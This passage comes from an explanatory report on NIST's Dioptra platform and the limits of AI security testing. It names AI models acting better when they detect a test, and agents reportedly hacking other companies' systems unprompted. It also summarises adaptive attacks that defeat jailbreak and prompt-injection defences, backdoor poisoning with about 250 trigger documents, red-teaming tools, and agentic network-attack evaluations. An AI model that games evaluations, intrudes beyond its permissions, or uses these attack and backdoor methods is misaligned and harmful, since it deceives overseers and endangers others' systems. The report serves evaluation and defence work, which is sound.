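Even if an attack fails in all 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attack with that success rate would have a 5% chance of failing all 50 times. Lowering the upper limit to 2% takes about 150 attempts without a success.

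### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The road department wrote its 100 attack emails before it built the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter would write different emails, so 2% is probably too low for that attacker. The adaptive attacks on image classifiers in the previous section showed how large this error can be, and language models have the same problem.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers also held a red-teaming contest with more than 500 participants, who found ways past every defence they faced.

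The attackers in these results were skilled, had plenty of computing power and knew how the defence worked. A casual attacker would do worse, and a filter that stops only casual attackers may still be worth having. But the study is strong evidence against accepting a defence just because it blocks a fixed list of prompts.

NIST's centre had the same experience on a smaller scale. Against one agent, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new attack from the centre's red team succeeded 81% of the time. FedScoop reports that the centre concluded that evaluations need to adapt and anticipate weaknesses that may not yet be known. Somebody therefore has to keep writing new attack emails for Dioptra, though the old ones remain useful for regression testing.

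### Poisoned training text

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can publish. It used to seem reasonable to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain share of this text, so large models would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make all four sizes produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up a far smaller share of its training data, about 0.00016%.

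Given this result, the tester of a language model should vary the number of poisoned documents and report both the number and the share. The sign-reader tests, by contrast, measured the strength of the attack by the share of poisoned photographs.

In the study, 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish, a simple behaviour that is easy to notice. More complicated behaviours may take more documents. The models were also small compared with today's frontier models, and the pattern may not continue at larger sizes.

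Few Dioptra users could repeat the whole experiment. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens would therefore take about 19 months on a graphics card that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The smallest model, trained on about 12 billion tokens, would take around 30 hours. A company that fine-tunes an open model, which means training it further on its own documents, can run a test that needs much less computing and is closer to the company's real risk.

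That company could adapt the sign reader's backdoor test by fine-tuning one copy on clean documents and others on the same documents plus 50, 250 or 500 poisoned ones. In Dioptra, the number of poisoned documents would be an entrypoint parameter.

A buyer of a finished model can't do much about a trigger they don't know about. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word triggers, far too many to try one by one.

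### Inspect, garak and PyRIT

Most of the work in the road department's test would have been easier in a tool built for language models. Inspect, garak and PyRIT are free, open-source Python tools that can already connect to many local and remote models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, develops Inspect. A test in Inspect has a dataset of cases, a solver that gets the model or agent to respond, and a scorer that grades the responses. Inspect includes ready-made scorers, sandboxes for agents and a setting for repeating each case, and it saves readable logs of the conversations. For the road department, the tester would still have to write the emails, the fake mailbox and the check for the outside address.

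Nvidia maintains garak, which scans a model for known weaknesses. The tester chooses a model and probes (sets of attack prompts), and garak sends the prompts and checks the answers. AppSec Santa's *Garak vs Promptfoo* counts more than 120 probe modules and lists an HTML report and a log of successful attacks among the outputs. Running garak is the quickest way to get a first result, but most of its prompts are fixed and public, so a developer may have trained the model or its filter to recognise them.

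Microsoft's PyRIT is meant for red teams. It can rewrite attack prompts in many ways and use one language model to attack another over a long conversation, changing its approach after each reply. That makes it better suited than garak to defences that have never been tested against adaptive attacks, but it takes more skill to use and its results are harder to interpret.

| Tool | Ready-made for language models | What the tester still has to do | Best use |
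|---|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | Job queue, stored settings and snapshots | Write the model connection, attacks, repetition and grader, and probably build a worker | Keeping tests of many kinds of model in one place |
| Inspect | Model connections, agents, sandboxes, scorers, repetition | Write the cases and any special scorer | Planned, repeatable tests of models and agents |
| garak | Model connections, attack prompts, automatic checks | Choose probes and check the flagged answers | A quick first scan |
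| PyRIT | Model connections, changing attacks over several turns, scorers | Define the goal and guide the attack | Red-teaming a particular system |

A team can also run one of these tools inside Dioptra. NIST says Dioptra's plugin system can import existing Python packages, so a plugin task should be able to start an Inspect test and return its log, which Dioptra then saves as an artifact. The team needs a custom worker with Inspect installed. It also needs a small trial run, because NIST doesn't describe this combination. This setup makes sense for an organisation that already uses Dioptra for image classifiers and wants all its records in one system. Other organisations would have to install and maintain a second platform for records that Inspect mostly keeps already.

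### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

None of these tools comes with an agreed procedure for a prompt-injection test. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that red-teaming practices vary widely and have few established standards.

NIST's closest document is AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents, released on 30 January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI systems.

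ExecutiveGov reports that, according to the draft, benchmarks suit structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers and are less suitable for subjective or changing ones. In the road department's test, the check for an outside address is easy to verify, but the task isn't stable, because attackers change their emails when a defence changes. The draft can therefore help the department define, run and report its test with 100 fixed emails, but following it won't make those emails a strong attack.

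Agents create further difficulties because an average score doesn't show how consistently they perform. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of agents. An agent that forwards each email correctly nine times out of ten may have the same average score as one that always handles the same nine emails out of ten correctly and always fails on the tenth, but the second is much easier to fix.

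An international guide to automated evaluations from July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out red-team testing, even the parts that testers can automate. It also leaves problems specific to agents, such as configuring the sandbox, to other documents, including AI 800-2. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and expects its AI centre to produce guidelines for other types of evaluation. For now, a team that tests for prompt injection has to write its own protocol. Before running the first job, the team should agree with whoever will rely on the result on the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts and the definition of success.

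## What a Dioptra test cannot show about frontier models

NIST built Dioptra to measure how far an attack reduces a model's performance. In its July 2024 announcement, NIST said users could learn "how often and under what circumstances the system would fail". But governments and developers also want to know what harm a frontier model could help someone do, what it does when it has tools and plenty of time, and whether it behaves differently during a test.

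A high score on a robustness test means that a model performs well when someone attacks it. For frontier models, a high score can be a bad sign, because the worry is often that the model or its user is the attacker. For example, a chatbot that correctly answers questions about nerve agents under every attack tried has perfect robust accuracy, even though its correct answers are dangerous.

| Question | What the tester measures | What the test needs besides software |
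|---|---|---|
| How far does an attack reduce performance? | The fall in accuracy, or the attack's success rate | An attack that suits the model and its defences |
| What harm could the model help someone do? | How much better people do with the model than without it | Participants, a comparison group, expert graders and sometimes a laboratory |
| What does it do with tools and time? | How far an agent gets in a long task | An isolated network, a large computing budget and often a model without its safeguards |
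| Does it behave differently when tested? | The gap between its behaviour in obvious tests and in realistic use | Convincing scenarios and access to the model's internals |

### Harm the model could help with

Uplift is how much better people perform with a model than without it. A benchmark can measure whether a model answers a laboratory question correctly, but not whether a beginner who reads that answer can then do the work. To measure uplift, a tester needs two groups of people, one with the model and one without, and a way to judge what they produce.

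*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks and could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) made up the core of a procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

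Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Two more successes would have put the language-model group ahead, so this result is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

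Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that using a language model improved success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The language-model group also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

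Comparing the trial with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices worked on a computer, shows the gap between knowing what to do and doing it in a laboratory. Access to language models raised the novices' accuracy on the computer tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. Someone who read only this paper would expect far more uplift in a laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

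Dioptra could have handled some of the trial's record-keeping. It could have run the statistical analysis as a job, saving a snapshot of the code and storing the anonymised results as an artifact, so that an auditor could repeat the analysis. It could also have stored the chat logs and the names of the models, which changed during the trial as companies released new ones.

Dioptra could not have supplied the participants, the biosafety level 2 laboratory, the safety training or the ethics board approval. It also isn't suited to recording the conversations as they happened, because a job's settings are fixed at the start, while participants decide what to ask as they go.

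Using Dioptra might even have damaged the trial. Hong and colleagues hid the list of group assignments from almost all the staff so that nobody could grade one group more leniently. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both groups before assessing them. Every user of Dioptra 1.1.0 can read everything on the installation, so the researchers would have had to store the list elsewhere.

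An auditor also cannot rerun a trial of this kind with the same participants, because they have now learned some of the skills. A replication would need new people and, by now, new models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved considerably since mid-2025.

NIST is still working out how testers should measure uplift. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft of Special Publication 2400-801 on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February.

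Human judgement also matters in tests of everyday harm. NIST (2025) reported on a pilot, ARIA 0.1, that tested chatbots with fixed prompts, red teams and ordinary users. Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations. In 964 risk assessments made before they had calibrated their judgements with one another, the annotators recorded a broken rule in 185 and no broken rule in 445. They couldn't decide in 111, and they gave no verdict in the remaining 223 because of how they had answered an earlier question.

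Risk scores also depended on the testing method. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, a travel-planning chatbot scored 0.72 with fixed prompts, 2.88 with red teams and 2.36 with ordinary users. A meal planner scored 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80. Dioptra could easily have run the fixed prompts, but they made the travel planner look safer than conversations with people did, and the meal planner riskier. NIST used only a handful of fixed prompts for each chatbot, so the gaps may partly reflect which ones it chose.

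### An agent with tools and time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures whether AI agents can break into computer networks. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps in nine stages. It must explore the network, break into machines, steal passwords and move from one computer to the next.

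*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up, in which the agent works in a virtual environment with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools. Each model gets five separate runs of up to 100 million tokens, and software condenses the agent's earlier work when it no longer fits in the model's memory. The score depends on how many stages the agent reaches, so a run that fails near the end scores higher than one that fails at the start.

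AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this attack and on a shorter one against an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in tokens raised scores by roughly the same amount. For example, a model that completed 4 steps with 1 million tokens and 7 with 10 million would complete about 10 with 100 million. AISI saw no point at which extra tokens stopped helping.

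A score from this test therefore means little without the token budget, just as a robustness score does without ε. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens will underestimate the model because the run ended too early. Stopping projected gradient descent after ten steps will overestimate a defence for the same reason.

If an agent reaches the database in one run out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is also wide, from about 0.5% to 72%. More runs would narrow that range, but a run of 100 million tokens costs $500 at the $5 per million tokens assumed in the previous section.

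In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. AISI had explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and given it access to the network, so the result doesn't show how often the model would attack without being asked.

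Dioptra could have recorded much of this test. The model's name and the token budget would be entrypoint parameters, each of the five runs would be a job, and the full log of the agent's commands would be an artifact. Dioptra stores a step number with every metric, so the tester could use the number of tokens used so far as the step number and plot progress against token use.

The simulated company is the hard part, and Dioptra doesn't include one. Specialists have to build the machines, plant realistic weaknesses, write the program that lets the model issue commands, and restore everything to the same state after each run. A developer also has to provide the model, perhaps before its release.

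The network must also be isolated. Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems without explicit human instruction. Testers should run any agent that can run programs outside Dioptra's workers and send Dioptra only the results.

Even a well-built test network may be too easy to attack if no one is defending it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that realistic tests probably need defenders who can notice an attack and respond. Such tests cost far more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. A rerun with different defenders, or with the same ones after they have seen the attack, could end differently even if every setting matched.

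### Behaviour that changes during a test

Anyone who relies on a test of a model's behaviour assumes that the model will act the same way afterwards. That assumption is safe for the sign reader unless somebody has planted a backdoor in it. But a frontier model may respond to clues that it is being tested, such as an artificial story or a company with an obviously made-up name. If it then follows the rules more carefully than usual, the test will make it look safer than it is.

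A tester can check whether an agent behaves differently during tests by giving it the same tasks in two forms, one written like a typical test and the other copied closely from real work. If the agent breaks a rule in 2 of 1,000 obvious tests and 30 of 1,000 realistic ones, that strongly suggests that the test conditions affect its behaviour, although the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways. If it breaks a rule twice in each set, the tester learns less, because the agent may behave consistently or may have recognised the realistic tasks as tests too.

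Testers can look for an answer inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A tester can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell from the activations whether the text came from a test or from real use. If the probe works, the tester can alter the activations the probe relies on and see whether the model breaks more rules.

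This evidence is still indirect. A probe may be detecting something that only correlates with tests, such as shorter prompts, and changing the activations may disturb the model in other ways.

With an open model, Dioptra could run much of this work, because a plugin task can read activations through PyTorch and save them. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, the activations take up about 1.3 MB per token, or about 1.3 GB for an answer of 1,000 tokens, so the tester would have to save only a few layers or tokens. For a closed model, the developer has to grant access to the internals or do the work itself.

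Dioptra's main strength, repeatability, doesn't help when a model behaves well because a test looks like a test. An exact rerun will contain the same signs and very likely produce the same good behaviour.

### How the 2024 announcement was read

Some of the confusion about what Dioptra can show dates from its release. NIST published the software together with draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people can use for good or harm. The guidance covers risks such as biological weapons and offensive hacking, and recommends seven approaches to reducing them. In the announcement's subheading, NIST describes this guidance as helping developers "evaluate and mitigate risks stemming from generative AI and dual-use foundation models".

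ADMIN Magazine applied the same words to the guidance and Dioptra together, so a reader could easily conclude that Dioptra tests whether a model would help someone make a weapon. SC Media's headline referred to "AI safety testing", though its article correctly described a tool for testing resilience to attacks. The law firm WilmerHale's *NIST Issues New AI Risk Mitigation Guidelines and Software* (2024) describes Dioptra as software for testing how AI systems respond to "cyberattacks", a word that suggests password theft more than altered inputs such as stop signs with stickers on them.

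Faegre Drinker's *NIST Makes Good on Biden’s Executive Order on AI* correctly describes Dioptra as a way to test how models respond to adversarial attacks. NIST also distinguished the two releases in its own list of work under the executive order, describing the guidance as a document about misuse and Dioptra as software that measures how attacks degrade performance.

NIST's announcement gives the broader reading some support, but its specific description of Dioptra is a better guide to what the software does. That description is about attacks that make a model perform worse. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said in the same announcement that generative AI brings risks unlike those of traditional software, and that the guidance documents and the testing platform would inform developers about "these unique risks". Her statement is true of some risks, since Dioptra can run a prompt-injection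 test if somebody writes one, but she was introducing five products at once.

The phrase "tested with Dioptra" in a vendor's brochure doesn't specify which test the vendor ran, and it is no evidence about weapons or hacking unless the vendor supplied a test of those things.

### Where the US government tests large models

The US government has other programmes for large models, mainly NIST's AI centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the centre test models before and after release (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

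Developers often give the centre versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets evaluators measure capabilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Edwards (2026) adds in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre began working in March with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. A public download like Dioptra can't provide this kind of access, which depends on agreements and trust.

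The second programme is a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can hack. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and the White House finished it by its deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Herald Business reports that companies would be "required" to provide new models to the government and "trusted partners" up to 30 days before release, but the government is only inviting them to take part.

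Little else is public. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and a White House official gave no details of the metrics or how the government will report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later confirmed that the White House hadn't published the framework. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

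NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) is more open about its methods. It accepts datasets and models from outside, according to its July 2026 road map (NIST, 2026). For example, a hospital could supply images and a task that nobody has published, and learn how leading models perform on it. A developer could see how its model compares with others on the sequestered data. NIST plans to publish scores with their uncertainty.

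AITE started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. MeriTalk reports that the first tests use models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. They measure how well a model does useful work. A buyer could therefore use AITE to check whether a model reads images accurately, but the first tests don't cover attacks or dangerous abilities.

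None of these three programmes is known to use Dioptra. NIST doesn't mention the software in its May announcement about the centre or in the AITE road map, and the hacking framework is secret. Any of them could still be using it internally. The Energy Department's Mjölnir, described earlier, is a separate platform for the power sector.

### The case for using Dioptra anyway

A supporter of Dioptra could reply that most of these limits come from the tests people supply, not from the platform. Dioptra runs Python code, which can start a hacking test as easily as it can add noise to a photograph. NIST now describes the platform as a tool for "evaluations" in general, which fits this view.

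The argument has some merit, because frontier tests also need good records. Comparing seven models at three token budgets, with five runs each, takes 105 runs. If somebody changes the agent's instructions halfway through, the later scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Dioptra's snapshots would help an auditor find that change.

Robustness also matters when assessing harm. If evaluators remove a model's safeguards and find that it still can't help a novice with a dangerous task, a jailbreak adds little risk for that task. If the model can help, the developer has to rely on its safeguards, and the share of jailbreaks that get through becomes one of the most important figures in the safety report. Dioptra could measure that share, provided somebody keeps writing new jailbreaks.

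Keeping records is a small part of the cost of frontier testing. A team that has paid for a simulated company or eight weeks of laboratory work can keep good records with tools other than Dioptra, such as Inspect.

The missing access controls are a bigger obstacle in frontier model tests than in ordinary robustness tests. Logs from a hacking test may contain working attacks, and logs from a biology test may contain instructions too dangerous to share. A separate installation for each project helps, but a team may also have to leave the most dangerous outputs out of the record, which makes the test harder for others to check.
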